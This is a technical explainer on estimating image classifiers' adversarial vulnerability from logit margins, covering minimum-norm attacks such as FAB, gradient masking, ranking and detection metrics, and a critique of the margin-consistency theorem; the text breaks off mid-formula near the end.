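# Predicting adversarial vulnerability from a network's own features with learned margin estimates

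## Adversarial examples, margins and features

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a machine-learning model's decision. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which use a picture's pixel values to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. Some pictures need only a tiny alteration before the decision changes, while others need a much larger one. Predicting adversarial vulnerability means telling these pictures apart without attacking each one.

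In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network labels correctly until one pixel is changed to green, when the label becomes "green light". They concede that the example is arguably artificial. The same network might also label a second, hypothetical photograph of a red light "red", but keep that label until the alteration is obvious to anyone. Because both unaltered photographs get the same label, the label can't be used to tell which decision is fragile.

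Differences of this kind are common. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) collected 19,025 photographs that seven different networks all classified correctly. Without any attack, adding random noise or changing the contrast altered at least one network's prediction on 9,615 of them. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a search for small label-changing alterations on 16,500 photographs. The alterations found varied in size by several orders of magnitude.

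### Scores, features and heads

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. In sequence, these layers turn the picture into a vector of activations, called *features*. The last step is linear and computes a score f_k = w_k·h + b_k for each class k, where h is the feature vector and w_k and b_k are the weights and offset for that class. These scores are the *logits*, and the model's decision is the class with the highest logit. The *logit margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

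Classifiers usually output probabilities instead of logits. The *softmax* function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. The order of the classes stays the same, so softmax never changes the decision.

A *head* is a small network that takes a fixed model's features as input and outputs one quantity. The model already computes these features for every picture, so running a head adds little computation. If the features hold enough information, a head could use them to estimate how far a picture is from a change of label.

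The distance between a picture and its altered version is the size of δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The *l2 norm* of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *l-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single value. The *ε-ball* around a picture contains all inputs within distance ε of it in the chosen norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit is an l-infinity distance of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Neither norm models human perception perfectly, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but both make it possible to specify exactly which changes an attacker may make.

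The *input margin* is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision:

d_in(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : decision(x + δ) ≠ decision(x) }

Zhao calls the input margin the local robust radius, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it the maximal safe radius. A *vulnerable input* is an unaltered input whose input margin is at most ε. Whether an input is vulnerable therefore depends on the model, the norm and ε as well as the input itself.

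### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

Let the input be two numbers, x = (0.6, 0.5), and let a linear classifier choose between classes A and B using the scores

f_A = 2x₁ + x₂

f_B = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.1

The scores are 1.7 and 1.0, so the decision is A, with a logit margin of 0.7 and a softmax probability of about 67%.

The decision changes on the line where the two scores tie. The distance to that line is the logit margin divided by the *dual norm* of the difference between A's and B's weights, (2, 1) − (−1, −3) = (3, 4). The dual norm is not always the same as the norm that measures the change. The l2 norm is its own dual, so the divisor is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the distance is 0.7/5 = 0.14. The dual of l-infinity is the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values, so the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 0.7/7 = 0.1.

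Both answers are easy to check. Lowering each coordinate by 0.1, to (0.5, 0.4), makes both scores 1.4. The shortest straight-line move ends at (0.516, 0.388), where both scores are 1.42. The l1 norm appears because an l-infinity limit lets every coordinate move by the full amount at once, so every weight contributes to closing the gap. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the general rule that, for a change measured in l_p, the gap is divided by the l_q norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

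Doubling every weight and offset doubles the logit margin to 1.4 and raises the softmax probability to 80%. But the boundary does not move and the distances are still 0.14 and 0.1, so a logit margin alone does not measure distance to the boundary.

The rule also shows why tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, describes each picture with 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier's weight difference has size 1 on each number and the logit margin is 10. The l2 distance to the boundary is then 10/√3,072, or about 0.18. The l-infinity distance is 10/3,072, or about 0.0033, which is less than a single brightness step. Zhao's basic explanation for why high dimension favours the attacker is that tiny contributions from thousands of coordinates can add up.

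### Why the division fails in a deep network

The last layer of a deep network is linear in the features, so the same division works there. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that dividing each logit gap by the dual norm of the corresponding weight difference, and taking the smallest result, gives the exact distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. But the map from pixels to features is nonlinear, and it stretches some directions and squeezes others by amounts that vary from image to image. A given distance in feature space therefore has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

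One could instead divide by the slope of the logit gap with respect to the pixels, measured at the image. This would be exact if the slope stayed constant all the way to the boundary, but it generally does not. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away in others.

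When the decision boundary is curved, the l2 and l-infinity norms can also order inputs differently. In the linear example, the l-infinity distance is 5/7 of the l2 distance for every input, so both norms give the same order. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) replaces the straight line with a parabola and constructs points that all lie at l2 distance 1 from it but at different l-infinity distances. An estimate that orders inputs well in one norm may therefore order them badly in another.

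Computing the exact input margin is impractical for networks of any useful size. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) note in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case as networks grow. They searched for the smallest l-infinity change that would make a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units output a given wrong digit, and only 38 of 90 searches finished. In practice, researchers run minimum-norm attacks, which return the smallest change they can find. The size of that change is an upper bound on the input margin.

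### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

*Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial examples. Each step searches the ε-ball for a change that raises the model's loss (its training error), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect by computing exact margins, the smallest changes that cause a misclassification, for an ordinary digit classifier and an adversarially trained one. On the 35 searches that finished for both, the average margin was 0.039 for the ordinary classifier and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, 4.2 times as large.

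*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under attack within ε. It describes the model as a whole, and the figure says nothing about which inputs fail. The results of Paiton and colleagues let one look a little closer, because they attacked 100 test images that both of their networks had classified correctly and reported accuracy at several l2 sizes. Dividing out each network's accuracy on unaltered images turns those percentages back into counts:

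| Largest l2 change allowed | Images still correct, ordinary network | Images still correct, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

At a limit of 0.5, every image is vulnerable on the ordinary network, so there is nothing to predict. On the adversarially trained network, 28 images are vulnerable and 72 are not, so a score that separates them would be useful. Ngnawé and colleagues restrict their study to robustly trained models for this reason, and suggest that input margins may not be meaningful in models with no robust accuracy. That seems slightly too strong, because the ordinary network's images do differ. At a limit of 0.1, 46 of them are vulnerable, and the rest become vulnerable at larger limits. The customary threshold is too large to distinguish them.

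Many inputs remain vulnerable after adversarial training. One of the stronger CIFAR-10 models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73% at 8/255, so an attack can make the model misclassify about 24% of test images that it otherwise gets right. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), a study of tissue images, still describes the gap between the two accuracies as significant.

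### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers have trained detectors on a classifier's internal activations to tell whether its decision is wrong, whether a small change to the input could flip the decision, and whether someone has already altered the input. The methods for these three tasks look similar.

A vulnerability score cannot establish that a decision is mistaken, as Ngnawé and colleagues stress. In the linear example, the calculation of 0.14 and 0.1 did not use the correct label. If the right answer for x = (0.6, 0.5) was B, the decision is wrong, but the input margin is unchanged. A model can therefore be wrong about a picture far from any boundary and right about one very close to a boundary. Estimating whether a decision is mistaken is a separate task, called failure prediction.

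Definitions in the literature mix two reference points, the correct label and the model's own decision. Zhao uses the first to define an adversarial example and the second to define the local robust radius. When predictions are judged against the correct label, a misclassified picture counts as a failure even without a perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The input margin is measured relative to the model's own decision, so misclassified pictures have one too.

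Detecting adversarial examples means determining whether someone has already altered an input, while predicting vulnerability means finding original pictures that lie close to a decision boundary. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) proposed training a small network on a classifier's intermediate features to tell adversarial examples from original pictures. A good vulnerability score would also flag an altered picture that has only just crossed a boundary, because the picture is still close to it. An attacker can avoid this by pushing the picture well past the boundary.

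### How to grade an estimate

Suppose a head produces these estimates for four pictures. Only their order matters.

| Picture | Input margin | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 1 |
| Q | 0.02 | 3 |
| R | 0.04 | 2 |
| S | 0.05 | 4 |

*Kendall's tau* compares the two orders pair by pair. Four pictures make six pairs. The estimates agree with the input margins on five and reverse one, Q and R. Tau is the difference between those counts divided by the total, (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, here 5/6. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that three in four pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that half are, the same as random ordering would give on average.

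Often we only need to know whether the input margin is at most ε. Vulnerable inputs are then the positives, and the usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, explain it as the probability that a random positive ranks ahead of a random negative. If ε is 0.03, P and Q are vulnerable. There are four pairs of one vulnerable and one non-vulnerable input, and the estimates rank three of them correctly, so AUROC is 0.75. If ε is 0.015, only P is vulnerable, and the same estimates rank all three of its pairs correctly, so AUROC is 1.

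AUROC ignores pairs that fall on the same side of ε, and many of the pairs it counts are far apart and easy to order, so it tends to be higher than tau. For one CIFAR-10 model, Ngnawé and colleagues report a tau of 0.75, which means roughly 87% of pairs are in the correct order, and an AUROC of 0.954.

The *false positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR@95) is the share of non-vulnerable inputs that the score flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. With a rate of 20% and 10,000 pictures, of which 4,000 are vulnerable, the score catches 3,800 and raises 1,200 false alarms. If only 400 are vulnerable, it catches 380 and raises 1,920 false alarms, so a monitor that could be usable in the first case would raise mostly false alarms in the second.

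*Precision*, the share of flagged inputs that really are vulnerable, captures that difference. The *AUPR* is the area under the curve of precision against the share of vulnerable inputs caught, over all thresholds. A random score flags vulnerable inputs in proportion to their number, so its precision equals their share of the data at every threshold, and so does its AUPR. Hermary and colleagues find that random scores reach an AUPR of about 0.90 when 90% of the inputs are positives, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) states the same rule for average precision, a closely related metric. Ngnawé and colleagues give 0.5 as the random value for both AUROC and AUPR, which is right for AUROC but holds for AUPR only when half the inputs are vulnerable.

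The slip matters when comparing models. For one model on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs, in 100 classes), they report an AUPR of 0.99. Its accuracy is 53.83% and its robust accuracy is 18.95%, so between 35% and 81% of the test images are vulnerable, and a random score could reach an AUPR of 0.81. A CIFAR-10 model with an AUPR of 0.81 does much better than chance, because at most 36% of its test images are vulnerable. Part of the gap between the two AUPRs comes from the different shares of vulnerable images.

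AUROC has no such moving baseline. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common complaint that AUROC is "optimistic" when positives are rare, because its probabilistic meaning never changes. That is correct, but AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms are false. In a simulation with few positives, *Metrics reloaded* shows a score with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. AUROC is safer for comparing models with different shares of vulnerable inputs, but precision is better for judging whether users could tolerate the false alarms.

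## Measuring the margins used as training targets

A head that estimates input margins learns from a few thousand images whose margins have already been measured by a slower method. Exact measurement works only for small networks. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and dividing the logit gap by the dual norm of its gradient gives an exact distance. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred units, and an exact solver has to rule out every pattern that could contain a closer boundary. Solvers can discard many patterns at once, but Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations, fewer than the networks in their own study have.

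Minimum-norm attacks give only an upper bound on the true margin, because the search may miss a smaller change that also flips the prediction. A better attack can therefore only lower the measured margin.

### How the FAB attack works

Ngnawé and colleagues measured their margins with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It starts at the original picture and repeats these steps:

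1. Linearise. At the current point, FAB computes each rival class's logit gap and the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels. Dividing the gap by the gradient's dual norm estimates the distance to that class's boundary. FAB picks the nearest one and treats it as a flat plane.
2. Project. It finds the point on the plane nearest to the current point, and also the point on the plane nearest to the original picture, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
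3. Mix. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed about 5% further to help it cross the real boundary. The original's projection gets more weight when the current point is far from the plane, up to a cap of 10% on CIFAR-10.
4. Move back. If the decision has changed, FAB records the distance if it is the smallest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again from there.

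At the end, three cheap steps search the line between the original and the best altered picture for a closer crossing.

A picture with one pixel is enough to show why moving back matters. Let the pixel's value be x = 0.25 and the logit gap be 1 − 4x², so that the decision changes at x = 0.5 and the true margin is 0.25. At the start the gap is 0.75 and its slope is −2, which puts the estimated boundary 0.375 away, at 0.625. The decision has indeed changed there, but the recorded margin is half as large again as the true one. FAB moves back to 0.5875, where the slope is −4.7, and the new estimate of the boundary is 0.5065. The recorded margin falls to 0.257, and one more round brings it to 0.2504. (This leaves out the 5% push, and with one pixel the two projections coincide, so mixing has no effect.)

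DeepFool, an older attack built on the same linearisation, stops as soon as the decision changes. In this example it would report 0.375.

FAB can also restart from random points near the original, which improves the result but takes longer. Croce and Hein report 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10 restarts and 12,093 seconds with 100. At those rates, labelling the 5,000 images that Ngnawé and colleagues used to train their head would take about 1.7 hours with 10 restarts or 17 hours with 100.

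A targeted version of the attack aims at one likely wrong class at a time and accepts any change of decision. Croce and Hein say that it almost always gives lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ngnawé and colleagues used the untargeted version, so they could probably have tightened some of their margin estimates.

### Other minimum-norm attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the original class's remaining lead in the model's scores. The right weight differs between pictures, so CW has to run repeatedly to find it. The Brendel-Bethge attack (BB) starts from a picture that the model already assigns to another class and follows the boundary between the classes towards the original picture. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) proposed a third approach, FMN, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks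 through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN sets a limit on the size of the change and takes a gradient step towards misclassification within that limit. The limit shrinks after each success and grows after each failure.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 queries, where each query is one pass through the network. These are the median l-infinity margins they measured on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For comparison, 8/255 is about 0.031.

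| Attack | Model 1, settings tuned per image | Model 1, same settings for all | Model 2, settings tuned per image | Model 2, same settings for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| BB | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| FMN | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.042 |

The three attacks nearly agree when carefully tuned. With one setting for all images, which is how most people would label a training set, FAB's median margin on the second model is 24% higher than FMN's. Pintor and colleagues were testing their own attack, so their comparison should be read with some caution, but the smaller margins are real because each comes with an altered image that changes the model's decision.

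Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training, only tests whether some change within a fixed ε fools the network, so estimating a margin with it requires running it at many values of ε. Croce and Hein compared PGD with FAB on six models, some for digits and some for CIFAR-10, at five thresholds each. In l-infinity, average robust accuracy was 46.1% under PGD and 45.5% under FAB. In l2 the figures were 44.9% and 35.6%, so PGD missed many alterations that FAB found. But for one model and threshold in l-infinity, FAB left robust accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did.

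### Combining attacks to measure the overshoot

Every attack gives an upper bound on the margin, so one can run several on each picture and keep the smallest result. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks against this minimum. It found significantly different results from different libraries' versions of the same attack, as well as five programming errors. Many implementations also return the last altered picture they tried, even if an earlier one was closer to the original. It therefore makes sense to check the code as well as the choice of attack when labelling a training set.

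In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned the yardstick into a method. They call the smallest margin that any attack in a pool finds for a picture the *attack frontier*, and they choose combinations of attacks that come close to it on a limited number of queries. Their score is a ratio of areas under robustness curves, which simplifies to

score = (L − m) / (L − m*)

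Here L is the largest frontier margin among correctly classified pictures, m* is the average frontier margin, and m is the average margin that the attack measured (counting anything above L as L). If the average frontier margin is a third of the largest, a score of 99% means that the measured margins are 2% too large on average, not 1%.

The paper scores combinations of attacks and gives no overshoot for FAB alone. The closest figure is for AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks that includes FAB. On 13 models not used to choose the combinations, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% in l-infinity. Its lowest score in l2 was 93.7%, which implies margins about 13% too large under the same one-third assumption. That model's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest combination, so AutoAttack missed a successful alteration for at least 48 of the 1,000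 test images.

For l-infinity, the selection procedure divided 12,000 queries among three attacks, although it could have used them all to rerun one. This suggests that no single attack finds the closest adversarial example for every image. AutoAttack's l-infinity results are therefore likely to overstate how well FAB performs alone, since AutoAttack includes three other attacks that can succeed where FAB fails.

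The frontier is an upper bound, so the true overshoot can be larger than these scores imply. Computing a guaranteed lower bound on the margin as well can limit the uncertainty. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed both bounds for ten handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the guaranteed bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the margins PGD found. The true margins lie between the two. Loose lower bounds may account for much of the gap, but nobody can tell how much from the two bounds alone.

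### When an overshoot becomes a wrong label

Suppose a picture's true margin is 7/255, but the attack measures it as 9/255. At a threshold of 8/255 the picture is vulnerable, but it is labelled "robust" because the attack found no alteration small enough. A correctly working attack cannot make the opposite mistake, because a picture is labelled "vulnerable" only when the attack has found an alteration that proves it.

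The effect on a head depends on whether the overshoot is even. If every measured margin were 9/7 of the true one, the pictures would stay in the correct order and Kendall's tau would not change. But every picture with a true margin between about 6.2/255 and 8/255 would still be labelled on the wrong side of the threshold. An uneven overshoot can also change the order. If a second picture has a true margin of 8.5/255 and the attack measures it at 8.6/255, the labels wrongly rank the first picture as the safer of the two.

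These errors affect testing as well as training. A head that correctly estimated 7/255 for the first picture would be scored as raising a false alarm. Worse, if the attack tends to fail on pictures with recognisable features, a head can learn to predict those failures and score better for it on a test set labelled by the same attack.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked their margin labels against AutoAttack. For each model, they compared the share of test images that it classified correctly and that had a FAB margin above 8/255 with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two would be equal if both attacks were perfect. The average absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

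That is reassuring for the vulnerable-or-not labels at 8/255, but AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the two measurements are not independent, and an average over models can hide a large disagreement on one of them. The check also covers only that threshold, so it could not detect an attack that measured 20/255 for a picture whose true margin is 12/255. That error would enter both the head's training target and the tau used to grade the head.

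### Whether attacks agree on the order

The choice of attack matters less for a head that only has to rank pictures if different attacks rank them in much the same order. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested whether attacks agree in this way while building a detector of easily attacked pictures. They measured each picture's margin on three networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They then repeated the measurement with PGD, CW and three other attacks.

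The *Spearman correlation* between the attacks' results, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of values, ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the margins had a bell-shaped joint distribution, this would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.63 to 0.81, so two attacks would put roughly 81% to 90% of pairs in the same order. This is good agreement for an attack as crude as FGSM, but the attacks would still disagree on between a tenth and a fifth of pairs, and a head trained on FGSM labels would learn FGSM's mistakes among those pairs.

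The margin sizes agreed much less well. When Raina and Gales replaced FGSM with PGD, they lowered their threshold for an easily attacked picture from 0.05 to 0.03 and for a robust one from 0.39 to 0.10. Margins from a weak attack may be good enough for ranking, but a threshold set with one attack can't be reused with another.

Agreement between attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two attacks can miss the same alteration and so agree on a wrong answer about the picture. Most attacks follow the same gradients, and Pintor and colleagues point out that many are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together.

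### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when a model's gradients give an attack little useful direction even though some small change to the input would change the model's decision. The scale of the logits alone can cause it. If the logits are large enough, the softmax probability of the predicted class is almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual training loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops changing the input.

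Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model where this had happened. Standard PGD left a robust accuracy of 90.2% at 8/255. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced that to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without adjustment. It divides the logit gap by its gradient, so any common scale factor cancels.

Rescaling is also an easy way to test margin labels. If multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the measured margins, the error comes from the attack.

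FAB can still fail under some forms of gradient masking. On one robustly trained digit classifier, Pintor and colleagues measured a median l1 margin of 109.4 with FAB and 1.96 with FMN, even after tuning both attacks for each image. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images hinder attacks on such models. Running more gradient-based attacks may not help. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their own pool of attacks cannot faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest adding CW where FAB fails to find the closest adversarial example, but CW also relies on gradients.

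A stricter test checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) changes the model's last linear layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the ε-ball. An attack that fails to find it is too weak to trust on the original model. The test would have exposed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 published defences that other researchers later broke. An attack should at least pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that it finds the smallest change. The test has to be modified for models without a linear last layer, but the classifiers whose features feed a margin head usually have one.

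## The logit margin as an estimate that needs no training

Measuring input margins with attacks is slow. A possible substitute is the logit margin, which any classifier produces in an ordinary forward pass, without training an extra head on attacked images. Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well it ranks inputs by their input margins. It did surprisingly well on most adversarially trained image classifiers, given that the two quantities need not agree.

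### Distance to the boundary in feature space

Suppose a model assigns an input with features h to class i. A change η to the features makes class i tie with a rival class j when

(w_i − w_j)·η = −(f_i − f_j)

By Hölder's inequality, the left side is never larger in size than ‖w_i − w_j‖_q ‖η‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So η must have length at least (f_i − f_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖_q, and some η has exactly that length. The distance to the nearest decision boundary in feature space is the smallest of these values over all rivals:

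d_feat(x) = min over j ≠ i of (f_i − f_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q

The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose classes A, B and C have scores 5, 4 and 3.5, and A's weight vector is at distance 1 from B's and 3 from C's. The boundary with B is then 1 away and the boundary with C is 0.5 away, but the logit margin compares A only with B.

If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance c apart, c factors out of the minimum and d_feat equals the logit margin divided by c. Because c is the same for every input, ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by d_feat.

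Real weight vectors are only roughly equidistant. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margin with the exact distance on 26 models. On the 13 CIFAR-10 models, using the exact distance raised Kendall's tau by about 0.02 on average and by 0.04 at most. On the 13 CIFAR-100 models, tau changed by at most 0.01. They call the difference negligible, which is fair for the ranking but slightly understates the effect on false alarms. On one CIFAR-10 model, the exact distance cut the false positive rate at 95% detection from 30.9% to 25.7%.

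They prefer the logit margin because searching over all rivals can take a second instead of microseconds. Most of that time looks avoidable, because the weights are fixed and one can compute the norms once. Each CIFAR-10 image then needs nine divisions.

### Margin consistency and its theorem

Write d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model *margin-consistent* if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

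d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) ⇔ d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

Margin consistency requires only that the logit margin and the input margin rank inputs in the same order. The two-class linear classifier in the first section is margin-consistent because its logit margin is always 5 times its l2 input margin.

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to detect vulnerable inputs perfectly at every ε. Detection is perfect at a given ε if, for any finite set of inputs, there is a cut-off λ such that the inputs with d_in ≤ ε are exactly those with d_out ≤ λ.

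Sufficiency is easier to prove. For a margin-consistent model, let x₀ be the vulnerable input with the largest input margin, and set λ = d_out(x₀). An input x is vulnerable exactly when d_in(x) ≤ d_in(x₀). By margin consistency, this is equivalent to d_out(x) ≤ d_out(x₀) = λ. If the set contains no vulnerable inputs, any λ below the smallest logit margin works.

To prove necessity, suppose that x₁ has a larger input margin than x₂ but a logit margin that is no larger. At ε = d_in(x₂), x₂ is vulnerable and x₁ is not. Any cut-off λ high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁, so no cut-off separates them.

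This second argument has a gap, because a model can also fail the definition when two inputs have the same input margin. Suppose two inputs both have an input margin of 0.03, but their logit margins are 1 and 2. For ε below 0.03, neither is vulnerable, and λ = 0.5 flags neither. For ε of 0.03 or more, both are vulnerable, and λ = 2 flags both. Detection is perfect at every ε, yet the model is not margin-consistent, because the definition requires inputs with equal input margins to have equal logit margins.

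So the converse is false as stated, though it is easy to mend. One can exclude ties in the input margin, which costs little on a test set, where two measured margins rarely coincide exactly. Across the whole input space it is a poor fix, because infinitely many points lie at the same distance from a boundary. A better one is to weaken the definition to

d_in(x₁) < d_in(x₂) ⇒ d_out(x₁) < d_out(x₂)

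This condition is equivalent to perfect detection. If it holds, let λ be the largest logit margin among the vulnerable inputs. Every other input has a larger input margin than all of them, and therefore a logit margin above λ, so a cut-off at λ separates the two groups. If it fails, perfect detection is impossible by the necessity argument. Ties still matter, since no cut-off can separate two inputs with the same logit margin.

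The theorem covers only perfect agreement. Ngnawé and colleagues infer that the degree of margin consistency should determine how well detection works, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorem. Tau is computed over every pair of inputs, while detection at one ε depends only on pairs with one margin below ε and the other above it. Five of their models have a tau of 0.74 but AUROCs ranging from 0.944 to 0.968.

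The theorem also does not give the value of λ. The logit margin cut-off that detects 95% of vulnerable inputs at 8/255 ranges from 1.20 to 11.04 across the CIFAR-10 models tested, so each model needs its own cut-off.

### How well logit margins rank real images

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all with some form of adversarial training in l-infinity. Most came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, and they trained the rest themselves. For each model they ran the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images and compared the resulting input margins with the logit margins. These are eight of the 32 results, under the study's own labels for the models, with ε at 8/255:

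| Model | Dataset | Kendall's tau | AUROC | FPR@95 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| CU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.969 | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| HE1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.944 | 30.4% | 28.4% |
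| RI1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.966 | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% | 28.9% |

With DI0 and XU80 excluded, tau ranges from 0.68 to 0.85, so the logit margin orders roughly 84% to 92% of pairs correctly. AUROC ranges from 0.93 to 0.98 and the false positive rate from 12% to 33%.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 test images are vulnerable, which is consistent with both CU80's and XU80's accuracy. At 95% detection, either model's logit margin catches 2,850 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,250 images for CU80, so about 70% of the flagged images are vulnerable. For XU80, it wrongly flags about 5,840, so only 33% are vulnerable, compared with 30% if images were flagged at random.

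A more robust model does not necessarily have a more informative logit margin. XU80 has the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models and the second-lowest tau, while RI1 has the lowest robust accuracy of all 32 models and a tau of 0.83. The dataset seems to matter more. The median tau is 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100, and one training method used with the same architecture on both datasets gives the same two values. The study does not explain this.

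The result also extends beyond the main setting. On ten CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness in l2, with ε = 0.5, tau ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 and AUROC from 0.956 to 0.990. On five ImageNet models (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), with ε = 4/255 in l-infinity, tau ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 and AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images per model, and the only vision transformer among the five had the lowest tau.

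The results call for some caution because several of the 32 models share a training recipe, so the set amounts to fewer than 32 independent tests. The plots of AUROC at other values of ε also cover only one model per dataset, and that model has the highest tau in its dataset or ties for it.

The labels also have errors. The smallest change that flips an image's predicted class puts it on the boundary, where the logit margin is zero. On CU80, at least 1% of the altered images that FAB returned had a logit margin of 1.32 or more, while the detection cut-off was 2.02. FAB must have stopped some way past the boundary on those images, so their measured margins are too large. This affects few images, and such errors would more likely lower tau than raise it.

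### The two exceptions

DI0 and XU80 come from training methods that directly enlarge input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues credit DI0 to the wrong paper in their main results table, but their other tables and the accuracies on RobustBench show that it is the model from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018).

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image within the same ε. Ding and colleagues instead search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each training image, then lower the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. They stop doing this for an image once its margin, the size of that smallest change, reaches a cap. They argue that training with a fixed ε tends not to increase the margins of images that start near the boundary. In an l2 comparison, 37.8% of training images still had margins below 0.05 after ordinary adversarial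 training, compared with 20.4% after training with their method.

XU80 is the model of Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They computed how one step of ordinary adversarial training moves the boundary relative to each image. For about 29% of the images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer. Their own method therefore puts a cost on the margin R itself,

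cost(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) for R below a limit r₀, and 0 beyond it

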